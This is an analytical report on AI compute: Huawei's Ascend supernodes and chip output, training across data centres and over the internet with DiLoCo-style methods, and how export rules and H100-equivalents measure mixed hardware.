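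The Atlas 960 also changes where electrical signals are converted to light. Conventional transceivers do this at the edge of a circuit board, so the signal has to cross the board first. Huawei's new modules do it next to the processor. 陈 reports that about 5,500 of them replace 48,000 conventional transceivers and save more than 550 kW, or some 134 watts per chip. TechNode reports 40,000 conventional transceivers, but each new module replaces nine, which fits 48,000 better.

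Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C supernodes. If each has the full 384 chips, their combined peak 16-bit computing power is about that of 300,000 H100s. Huawei's statements about the 950 are harder to interpret, because it described Atlas 950 supernodes as in commercial use on the same day that its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, told journalists that those with the 950DT, the training version of the chip, were still in testing. Media OutReach Newswire's *Huawei designs computing system linking one million artificial intelligence processors* (2026), which carries Huawei's own account of the session, quotes him as expecting large-scale supply at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The 950PR, mainly for inference, was already on sale in modest quantities. Customers can also rent Ascend 950 clusters through a cloud service. TechNode's *Huawei sets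 commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gives its launch dates as 30 September in China and 30 November elsewhere.

Huawei was also deploying and testing a "SuperCluster" of 256,000 chips, and says its architecture can make a million processors work as one computer. Current hardware gives reason to doubt that claim. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on training software for Ascend supernodes, reports that latency is about ten times higher between supernodes than inside them, and bandwidth is correspondingly lower. Its software therefore splits the model within a supernode and places copies of it in different supernodes, much as Meta does with its buildings. A million chips connected this way would still be a cluster with fast and slow connections, even if they shared a single memory address space.

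### How much of the peak is usable

陈 reports a Huawei simulation of 100,000-chip clusters, in which communication could take more than 40% of training time and utilisation was often below 30%. A cluster built from 4,000-chip supernodes reached 2.75 times the utilisation of one built from eight-chip servers.

That gain is hard to reconcile with the other two figures unless the ordinary cluster performed very poorly. If its utilisation was close to 30%, the supernodes would have to reach more than 80%, far above the 55% that ByteDance reported for MegaScale. If the supernodes reached a more plausible 50%, the ordinary cluster would have been at 18%. Faster communication alone cannot easily explain the gain either. Eliminating communication delays that take 40% of the time would make a job 1.7 times as fast, and a gain of 2.75 would require those delays to take 64%. Some gain is credible, since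 larger scale-up domains do reduce waiting, but its size depends on a baseline that Huawei chose.

Most measurements on real hardware are of inference. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix and produced 1,943 tokens a second per chip, while DeepSeek reported an average of 1,850 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The close result is unsurprising, because the two chips have nearly the same memory bandwidth, which is usually what limits inference. The conditions also differed, since Huawei's figure comes from a controlled test and DeepSeek's from its public service. The paper's main claim is that CloudMatrix produces more tokens per unit of peak throughput. That measure favours the chip with the lower peak, and the paper compares CloudMatrix with Nvidia's older generation instead of the GB200.

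Researchers at DeepSeek concluded that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. The 910C's specified 16-bit peak is 79% of the H100's, so it delivered about three quarters of the performance its specification suggests. If the whole CloudMatrix fell short by the same proportion and Nvidia's rack did not, the CloudMatrix's 300 petaFLOP/s would drop to about 230, still more than the NVL72's 180. But the 60% figure is for a single chip, and no comparable outside test of a supernode training a large model appears to be public.

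Software accounts for part of the gap. Most AI code was written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Ascend chips need Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Zuo and colleagues call moving existing work to CANN "almost friction-free", but their results depended on new communication and attention routines written for this machine. *StrataCL* (2026) presented another communication library for CloudMatrix in July 2026, more than a year after the machine appeared, so engineers were evidently still finding performance that the standard software left unused.

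Customers with enough engineers can handle this work. Huawei's engineers reportedly worked with DeepSeek before the release of its V4 model in April 2026, and DeepSeek later released tools that let developers use one Python interface for both Nvidia and Ascend chips. Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) says these tools should make switching easier, but buyers still have to adapt their models and keep debugging and maintaining them. Training seems to be further behind. Xu said in September that he expected a lot of model training to move to the 950DT from 2027.

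If each chip were equally reliable, a cluster of 910Cs with the same peak performance as a cluster of GB200s would also break down about three times as often, not counting transceiver failures. Huawei claims 99.8% availability for the Atlas 960, but it has not yet published a record of interruptions in real training runs comparable to Meta's.

The extra electricity that Huawei's system uses costs little compared with the price of a Huawei chip. CloudMatrix draws 317 kW more than the roughly 242 kW that Nvidia racks would need to match its peak performance. At $56 per megawatt-hour, a price that Tom's Hardware gives for some Chinese regions in 2025, running it all year costs about $156,000 extra, or $400 per chip. Huxiu reports that a single 950PR sells for more than 80,000 yuan, roughly $11,000. Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of silicon but has plenty of power, having added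 as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has.

Power can still limit the size of a single site. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip division, said planners chose roughly 200,000 chips partly because of how much electricity one campus can receive. At CloudMatrix's rate of about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the 256,000-chip cluster would draw about 370 megawatts.

### How many chips Huawei can make

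Patel and colleagues saw CloudMatrix as evidence that export controls were failing. They thought Huawei was a generation behind in chips but perhaps a generation ahead in connecting them, and that its complete system could beat Nvidia's. That is a fair description of one machine, but a country's total computing power also depends on how many machines it has, and supernodes use up scarce parts quickly.

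Memory is the main example. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. CloudMatrix has 3.6 times as much HBM as the NVL72 but does only 1.7 times as much arithmetic, so it has about twice as much memory per operation. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so a CloudMatrix, which has 384 of these chips, needs 3,072. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung, before the US restricted sales. That is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, or about 4,200 CloudMatrixes.

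The processors came from abroad too. By the same account, TSMC in Taiwan made 2.9 million dies that Huawei obtained through another company, Sophgo, in breach of US sanctions. SemiAnalysis later expected this stock to run out within about nine months. The first supernodes are therefore much better evidence of what Huawei can design than of what China can manufacture.

Estimates of output vary, partly because they count different things:

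- The Decoder reports SemiAnalysis's figures of 507,000 Ascend chips shipped in 2024 and a projected 805,000 in 2025.
- Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025) describes a plan for about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across all Ascend models.
- Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) gives a target of about 750,000 950PRs in 2026.

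Huawei's target of 600,000 910Cs equals about 470,000 H100s in peak throughput at 16 bits, and its target of 750,000 950PRs equals about 380,000 H100s at 8 bits. The total of about 850,000 is probably too high, because the second target came months after the first and may partly replace it. Huawei may also have missed these targets.

These numbers are small compared with those for Nvidia's newest chips. Tom's Hardware lists 17.5 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits for a Rubin chip, so 750,000 950PRs have the same peak 8-bit performance as about 43,000 Rubins, or 600 racks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even after allowing for stockpiled and smuggled memory.

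The gap per chip has also grown. In 2025 one GB200 chip matched about three 910Cs at 16 bits, while at 8 bits one Rubin matches more than seventeen 950s. The ratios are not strictly comparable because the precisions differ, but the 950 is little or no faster than the 910C at raw arithmetic. Zuo and colleagues' results imply that a 910C can do about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit integer operations a second, more than the 950's floating-point rate. Huawei instead raised link bandwidth from about 0.7 to 2 TB a second per chip and added support for 8-bit floating-point numbers. The Ascend 960DT should double the 950's arithmetic rate in 2027, which would bring it level with the H100 at 8 bits.

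Analysts disagree on what limits production. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI consider memory the binding constraint. SemiAnalysis expected the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to have enough capacity, with 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Tom's Hardware instead blames SMIC's slow expansion and poor yields, meaning too many chips on each wafer are faulty. Huawei's Yu Chengdong has also said that China's advanced factories cannot supply both phones and AI chips. Both shortages are probably real, but recent evidence points more towards memory. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume and that Huawei did not name the source of its own. According to Huxiu, quoted prices for the 950DT rose by 20% to 50% in two months, mainly because HBM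 became more expensive.

Supply is almost certainly the limit for now. The 910C had sold out in China by August, and Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that domestic chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200. Xu said in September that Huawei did not "have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China" and had no plans for a full expansion abroad. Citing Huawei's data, he also said Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China, but US restrictions had by then removed most of Nvidia's sales there.

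Liao expects six or seven Chinese developers to train models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters over the next two years, and says they need clusters about the size Huawei is now testing. Six clusters of 256,000 chips would require 1.5 million Ascends. Making that many would take two years at the 2026 production target for the 950PR, and would leave no chips for inference.

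## Training across several data centres and over the internet

The limited electricity supply at any one site is one reason to spread a training run over several. Huawei's planners sized their largest cluster partly by the power one campus can receive, and American developers face a similar limit. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, the head of the utility NextEra said some US sites could readily support one gigawatt but five would "take some work". A developer can avoid this limit by building several smaller data centres and training one model across all of them.

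The same idea also attracts people without a large data centre. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that policy debates often confuse multi-site training with decentralised training. In multi-site training, which they call distributed training, one organisation coordinates the work across distant data centres. Their examples are OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5. In decentralised training, many independent parties contribute hardware over the internet. Strictly speaking, Kryś and colleagues reserve this term for projects without a central coordinator, though they acknowledge that nobody had fully achieved that by mid-2025. A decentralised project has to work with whatever hardware its contributors bring, whereas a single company can choose its chips and lay its own cables.

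### One developer with its own fibre

The simplest approach is ordinary data parallelism, in which every site holds copies of the model and the sites exchange gradients after each step. Epoch AI worked out what this would take for a 10-gigawatt training run in the eastern United States. It listed 23 gas power plants with a combined 10 GW of spare capacity. Each plant would supply a nearby data centre, and a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre would connect the data centres.

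The sites would hold about 51,000 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, or 3.7 million chips. At 30% utilisation, the chips could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times Epoch AI's estimate for training xAI's Grok 4, the largest run at the time. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.

Each step would process 1.1 billion tokens and take about 4.8 seconds. The sites would then have to add up 72 trillion gradients of 16 bits each, or 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). The data travels round the ring in both directions at once, so each link carries roughly this amount each way. At 6 petabits a second, that takes

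1.15 / 6 ≈ 0.19 seconds

Light covers a kilometre of fibre in 5 microseconds, so a trip round the ring adds 0.024 seconds. The exchange takes about 0.22 seconds in total, less than 5% of the training step. Even if every chip stood idle during the exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer.

A network carrying six petabits a second would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that it would cost only $410 million, with about $290 million for the fibre and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion it would cost to build the data centres. The racks would cost another $150 billion.

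Like the limits on a single cluster, this calculation depends on the batch size. The law mentioned earlier, in which the critical batch size grows with the number of training tokens to the power of 0.47, gives a batch of about 350 million tokens here instead of 1.1 billion. Steps would then last 1.5 seconds, and the exchange would add about 14% to the training time. Tripling the bandwidth would cut this to about 6%. Because most of the network's cost is in digging, the total would rise to about $710 million, still under 1% of the cost of construction. The chips could also reduce the added time by sending gradients during the backward pass, as they do inside a data centre.

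Failures are a bigger problem. At the rate Meta reported for 100,000 GPUs, a cluster of 3.7 million would have a failure about every 30 seconds. In this design, every site has to wait for all the others. Epoch AI acknowledges that a network of sites would be less reliable than one cluster but does not estimate the loss.

Companies have disclosed little about how they train models across data centres. Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested the approach with a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft has described plans for a network that would let it train across distant regions of its Azure cloud, including a multi-gigawatt site in Wisconsin. Kryś and colleagues note that the distances involved in training GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 are not public.

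A single site is still simpler to run and suits future methods that might need more communication. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to get as much power as they can in one place and to spread out only when they have to, probably for runs above 10 GW. The developer Crusoe says its Wyoming site, planned at 1.8 GW, could grow to 10 GW.

### How DiLoCo works

Dedicated fibre lets a developer keep the usual algorithm. Low-communication training changes the algorithm so that the sites exchange less data. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in *DiLoCo* (2023). Training proceeds in rounds:

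1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps, called inner steps, using AdamW, the most common procedure for updating a language model's weights.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The result, called a pseudo-gradient, records how far training has moved each weight.
4. The sites average their pseudo-gradients.
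5. An outer update uses this average to change the starting weights, and every site begins the next round from the result.

If θ stands for the weights at the start of a round and θₘ for those at site m after H steps, the average over M sites is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

If one weight starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94, the pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Subtracting this from 1.00 gives 0.92, the plain average of the two sites' weights. DiLoCo's outer update also includes Nesterov momentum, a running record of earlier changes, so a weight that has fallen in several rounds can drop below that average. Adding momentum produced much better models than plain averaging.

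The number of inner steps determines how far the sites' weights diverge. With one inner step and the simplest update rule, DiLoCo is the same as ordinary data parallelism. At the other extreme, the sites could train separately until the end and average their finished models. In between, each site calculates its corrections from weights that differ slightly from those at the other sites, which can make the model worse. The original experiments used up to 500 inner steps with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

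### Sending less data

Each exchange in DiLoCo is as large as in ordinary training but happens only once every H steps. Suppose two sites each train the 400-billion-parameter model from the worked case, with steps of 6 seconds. Ordinary data parallelism would send 800 GB each way in every step, which requires about 1,070 gigabits a second. If H is 24, the average falls to 44 gigabits a second. But the basic version of DiLoCo sends all 800 GB at the end of each round, so the link is idle for most of the round and the chips then wait during the transfer.

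A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges a different one at each step. The sites keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the update a step or more late. With 24 fragments, our two sites would send 33 GB per step at a steady 44 gigabits a second. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) describes a related method in which the whole exchange overlaps with the next round of training.

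Quantisation reduces the number of bits used for each value. Sending 4 bits instead of 16 would reduce the bandwidth needed in our example to 11 gigabits a second, about a hundredth of the original requirement. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests on a model of 2 billion parameters, 4 bits raised the loss (the model's prediction error) by 0.09%, but 2 bits raised it by 32% and 1 bit by 83%.

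Sparsification sends only the largest changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used SparseLoCo, which divides the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 values and sends the 64 largest from each. Each value sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, so a block needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 values at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, or 146 times as much. Each participant records what it left out and adds 95% of it to the next round's pseudo-gradient, so small changes that persist are eventually sent. This technique, called error feedback, may be why SparseLoCo can use 2-bit values when Google's test could not.

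### Training that continues when a site fails

With all these methods, every site must finish its steps before the next exchange can be completed. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind announced in April 2026, removes this requirement. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model. A separate program on ordinary processors, called the syncer, holds the shared weights. At each step, the syncer collects one fragment of the weights from whichever learners are ready, updates it and sends it back. It can do this with only one learner, but waits briefly for more if this will not delay training. Learners that have processed more text have more influence on the update. A learner that fails can copy recent weights from a healthy one and rejoin.

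Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, compares the system with ordinary data parallelism:

| | Data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth needed across eight data centres (gigabits a second) | 198 | 0.84 | Simulation |
| Useful training time with frequent failures | 27% | 88% | Simulation |
| Average benchmark score | 64.4% | 64.1% | Trained models |

The bandwidth figures are for a model of 5 billion parameters, with one-second steps and communication limited to 5% of the time. The figure of 0.84 gigabits a second includes 4-bit quantisation. With 16-bit values, Decoupled DiLoCo would need 3.3 gigabits a second, still a sixtieth of the usual amount.

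The comparison of useful training time is less fair. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips, and the 27% applies to training that cannot continue without the failed chips. Google's existing "elastic" method, which drops the affected chips and carries on, reached 58%. The simulation also assumes that each chip fails once a year, about three to ten times as often as Meta's figures imply. With 150,000 simulated chips, and so an eighth as many failures, elastic training reached 88% and Decoupled DiLoCo 98%. Decoupled DiLoCo still has an advantage, but it is probably much smaller at the sizes of today's clusters.

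The benchmark scores come from actual training on a trillion tokens. After the same additional training, the Decoupled DiLoCo model did worse on a test of general knowledge (18.6% against 21.4%) and much better on school mathematics (35.4% against 23.8%). Given differences this large on single tests, a difference of 0.3 points in the average means little. However, the models are small, with at most 9 billion parameters in the main quality comparison, and Google used only thousands of real chips.

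Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training ran about as fast as with the same system inside one data centre, and more than 20 times as fast as with ordinary data parallelism over the same links. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call the second comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning ordinary training across regions would reserve more bandwidth.

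The method can also use hardware that would otherwise be hard to combine. In one test, learners on two generations of Google's chips ran at different speeds. Waiting for the slowest would have left the chips training only 84% of the time, but the flexible syncer kept them all busy, and the final quality was about the same. In another test, Google simulated a job that could borrow three times its normal number of chips for part of the run. Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 62% of the original time, compared with 80% for data parallelism. A company with old or temporarily idle chips in several places could therefore do more training than the size of its largest cluster suggests.

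### What infrequent exchanges cost

Using more copies usually makes the model worse for the same amount of computation. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this in models of nine sizes in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. With eight copies and 30 inner steps, the loss was 3.9% higher than with data parallelism for a model of 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. Two copies did slightly better than data parallelism at 2.4 billion parameters. A single copy also did slightly better at every size they tuned fully, which suggests that the outer update helps training even without communication between copies.

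Making up for a 1% higher loss can take a lot of extra compute, because each further reduction in loss requires much more of it. Epoch AI interprets the results to mean that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to dividing training compute by 1.5. If the penalty keeps growing by a factor of 1.5 with each eightfold increase in copies, 10,000 copies would need about six times as much compute as a centralised run to reach the same quality.

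A sixfold compute penalty for 10,000 copies may be too pessimistic for large models. In Charles and colleagues' data, going from 1.3 to 2.4 billion parameters multiplied the training compute by 3.4 and lowered the ordinary loss from 2.460 to 2.326. On that slope, the loss of 2.351 with eight copies corresponds to a compute penalty of about 1.26. The same extrapolation to 10,000 copies then gives a factor of 2.8 instead of six.

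Neither number is reliable, because 10,000 is more than a thousand times the largest number of copies tested. Batch size would also become a problem. Charles and colleagues divided each batch among the copies. If 10,000 copies shared a batch of 16 million tokens, each would get 1,600 tokens, which is less than one of the 2,048-token passages used in the experiments. Much larger batches would avoid this but would bring diminishing returns.

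Other experiments have been less successful. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) tested a variant that did worse than data parallelism, and Douillard, Rush and colleagues note that later training did not close the gap. In *Import AI 418*, Clark describes DiLoCoX, a system from China Mobile and the startup Zero Gravity Labs. Its developers partly trained a model of 107 billion parameters on 160 Nvidia A800s, using software to slow the links to 1 gigabit a second. They claimed a 357-fold speedup with "negligible" harm, but the loss was 4.20, nearly 8% higher than the 3.90 from ordinary training. Google's experiments showed a far smaller increase. Clark points out that the developers did not disclose how much text they used, so the test shows that a model of this size can be trained over slow links but gives little evidence of its final quality.

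### Many contributors over the internet

Internet connections are much slower than links between a company's data centres. Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years using ordinary data parallelism over typical home connections with upload speeds of 60 megabits a second. Methods that need less communication have made decentralised training possible for much smaller runs. The table compares three of these runs with two models trained in conventional clusters. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The compute figures are calculated using the 6ND rule.

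| Model | Training | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 | 1.0 | 6.0 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 | 1.2 | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 | 1.1 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 | 1.4 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 70 | 2.0 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

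The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on up to 14 servers with eight H100s each. The servers computed for about 38 minutes, or 100 inner steps, and then spent about 8 minutes exchanging 8-bit updates. The organisers approved every participant.

Anyone with suitable hardware could help train Covenant-72B, which the company Covenant AI released in March 2026. Lidin and colleagues call it the largest decentralised training run to date. Up to 20 participants could contribute to each round, and on average 17 did. At least 70 took part at some point. In each round, participants computed for 20 minutes and exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5% of the time computing. Lidin and colleagues call this figure compute utilisation, but it does not measure how close the chips came to peak throughput. The batch size and timing they give imply that each chip did useful arithmetic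 at between a fifth and a quarter of its peak rate.

An open project has to guard against participants who submit faulty or copied work. In Covenant's system, a validator program tests a sample of the updates by measuring how much each one improves the model on a small amount of text. An honest participant's update should help more on the text assigned to that participant than on random text, so the validator gives a negative score when the reverse is true. The system also rescales unusually large updates so that no participant can dominate the average. It pays contributors through a blockchain.

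Covenant-72B performs well for a model trained in a decentralised way. It did about as well on MMLU as K2 and Llama 2 70B, which used somewhat more compute, but worse than both on other tests such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. The models were trained on different data, so these scores cannot isolate the effect of decentralised training. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so it was an old standard of comparison by March 2026.

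Lidin and colleagues say that the run used ordinary internet connections, with each node limited to 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. At 14 bits per value sent, one participant's update is about 2 GB, which would take 143 seconds to upload, and downloading 19 others would take about ten minutes. The timing makes more sense if the limits apply to each of a participant's eight GPUs. Each participant could then have downloaded at 4 gigabits a second, which is more typical of a data centre than a home.

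Each participant also needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which would cost about $330,000 at the price Epoch AI gives for a full rack. Covenant-72B therefore shows that small data centres with no prior relationship can train a model together, but not that people can do so on spare home computers.

Other projects try to include smaller machines. In DiLoCo, every participant has to hold a whole copy of the model. The startup Pluralis instead splits the layers among participants, as in pipeline parallelism, and compresses the results passed between them by a factor of up to 100. It has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way. The method suits larger models better, because doubling the width of a layer roughly doubles the data passed between layers but quadruples the arithmetic.

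Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones, is easier to distribute because participants can generate attempts with slightly outdated weights and send back only the text. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, combining the output of more than 800 nodes. But Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which it seemed to do worse than the model it started from, possibly for reasons unrelated to the decentralised training. Prime Intellect trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional cluster.

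### Can decentralised projects catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier runs. Their compute had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while compute for frontier runs was growing fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would close around the middle of 2031.

Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is unlikely to prevent larger training runs over the internet soon. To reduce communication, INTELLECT-1 used only infrequent exchanges and 8-bit quantisation. Using 4 bits and sending only a quarter of the values would allow a model eight times as large to be trained over the same connections. Under the Chinchilla rule, that model would use 64 times as much training compute. Communicating while computation continues could double the model's size again, which would multiply compute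 by another four. Together, these changes would take a run like INTELLECT-1 from 6 × 10²² to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is still about 30 times less than Grok 4, so reaching the frontier would require faster connections or further compression. Epoch AI acknowledges that many of the methods have not been tested at scale or in combination, but the Covenant-72B training run already compressed its updates more heavily than this calculation assumes, which supports the view that bandwidth is not the main obstacle today.

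Finding enough hardware is harder. Epoch AI put the effective throughput of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 300 times less than that of a leading data centre. Lidin and colleagues' figures imply only about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s during the Covenant-72B run, equivalent to 180 H100s at 40% utilisation. That would make the gap more than 4,000-fold.

In principle, a decentralised project has plenty of hardware to draw on, since the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s in late 2025 and the largest data centre held less than 2% of them. To judge how much a project could attract, Epoch AI looks at two earlier networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for protein research, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that rate, a 100-day run would reach 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the training compute of the largest Llama 3 model. This estimate is generous, since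 Kryś and colleagues warn that Folding@home's work was very different from AI training. Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would pay for a one-gigawatt AI data centre and a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

By these comparisons, decentralised runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000. Epoch AI says the current rate of growth could therefore last three to six years, but growth of 20-fold a year would reach those limits in only 1.3 to 2.8 years. In 2.8 years, frontier runs growing fivefold a year would go from 5 × 10²⁶ to about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Even a decentralised project on the scale of Bitcoin would then have about one-sixteenth as much compute, before any loss from infrequent exchanges. This strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion that decentralised training will not catch up this decade.

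Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, only about 1.6 times the compute of Consilience and still about 1,000 times less than Grok 4, a model from 2025. To stay on the 20-fold trend, a project would need to complete a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026, roughly 20 times the compute of Covenant-72B. A run well below the frontier can still matter to regulators, whose thresholds (covered in a later section) are easier to enforce when training happens in large data centres. But the companies with the most chips have little reason to pool them over the internet, because they can afford data centres that use them more efficiently.

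## Turning mixed hardware into one number

Analysts need a unit that covers different kinds of chips to compare a decentralised project with a data centre, or Huawei's output with Nvidia's. Counting chips is not enough, even within one product line. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, Google's partner in making TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. But their combined computing power doubled, because more of them were newer, faster models.

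The usual solution is to add up peak throughput. Analysts mostly do this in H100-equivalents, while US export law uses total processing performance, or TPP.

### H100-equivalents and TPP

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit rate, without sparsity, by that of an H100. Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI uses 8-bit rates because it understands that developers now widely use 8-bit numbers for inference and the major ones also train with them. It chose the H100 because that was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and because a familiar chip means more to readers than a total of operations.

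The US definition of TPP is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform each second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so the formula counts it as two operations. At 8 bits, an H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion steps a second, or 1,979 trillion operations. Its TPP is therefore

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

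The definition of chip performance in entry 3A090 of the US export control list includes every processing unit on the chip, ignores sparsity and uses whichever bit length gives the highest result. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), which writes these rules, revised the entry partly to simplify the calculation.

Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it operates on, which puts different precisions on one scale. An H100 performs half as many operations per second at 16 bits as at 8 bits, but the numbers are twice as long, so its TPP is the same. Most chips follow this pattern, and for them TPP and H100-equivalents give the same ratios. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* uses TPP to compare chips across precisions.

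For some newer chips, TPP depends on the precision used to calculate it. A Rubin chip's 8-bit peak of 17.5 petaFLOP/s gives it a TPP of 140,000, equal to about 9 H100s. Nvidia lists 50 petaFLOP/s for Vera Rubin at 4 bits. If that rate does not depend on sparsity or a similar shortcut, the TPP would be 200,000, equal to nearly 13 H100s.

The choice of precision can also change a comparison between countries. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated how much AI compute the US and China would gain from chips made in 2026 if China received none by export or smuggling. The estimated US advantage was 21-fold using the 8-bit rate of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin, and 49-fold using the 4-bit rate. The institute's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* found no evidence that anyone was using Blackwell's low-precision features at scale, so the 21-fold figure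 was closer to actual practice at the time.

US law also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres. An H100 has 814 square millimetres of silicon and a density of about 19. Under a limit on TPP alone, a manufacturer could sell four small chips, each with a quarter of the H100's TPP, and the buyer could join them. Each small chip would still have the H100's density, so a density limit can cover them. A manufacturer can lower the density by spreading the same circuits over more silicon, but this makes each chip more expensive to produce.

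### The H20 and the H100

Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market, within the US export limits of the time. It has far less arithmetic capacity than the H100 but slightly more memory, which is also faster.

| | H100 | H20 | H20 as a share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit peak (trillion operations a second) | 1,979 | 296 | 0.15 |
| TPP | 15,800 | 2,400 | 0.15 |
| Performance density | 19 | 2.9 | 0.15 |
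| Memory (GB) | 80 | 96 | 1.2 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| NVLink bandwidth (GB/s) | 900 | 900 | 1.0 |

For training, the ratio of 0.15 is the better guide. A chip can use each weight it loads for thousands of tokens in the batch, so it spends most of its time on arithmetic. Matching the 16,000 H100s in the earlier example would take about 107,000 H20s at the same utilisation.

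Inference has two phases, prefill and decode, which depend on different parts of the chip. Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* explains that the model first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes its answer one token at a time, reading all its weights from memory for each token.

Suppose a server with eight chips runs the 400-billion-parameter model from the worked case, now with 400 GB of 8-bit weights. Reading a prompt of 100,000 tokens takes 8 × 10¹⁶ operations, not counting attention. At peak throughput, this takes 5 seconds on H100s and 34 seconds on H20s.

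To write one token, the H100 server has to read 400 GB at 26.8 TB a second, which takes 15 milliseconds. The H20 server reads at 32 TB a second and needs 12.5 milliseconds. For a single user, the H20 server is therefore 1.2 times as fast.

This advantage disappears when a server handles many short conversations at once. The server can read the weights once for all of them, but each conversation adds arithmetic. The H20 server reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 conversations and the H100 server at about 295. With 300 conversations, generating one token for each user takes about 100 milliseconds on the H20 server and 15 on the H100 server.

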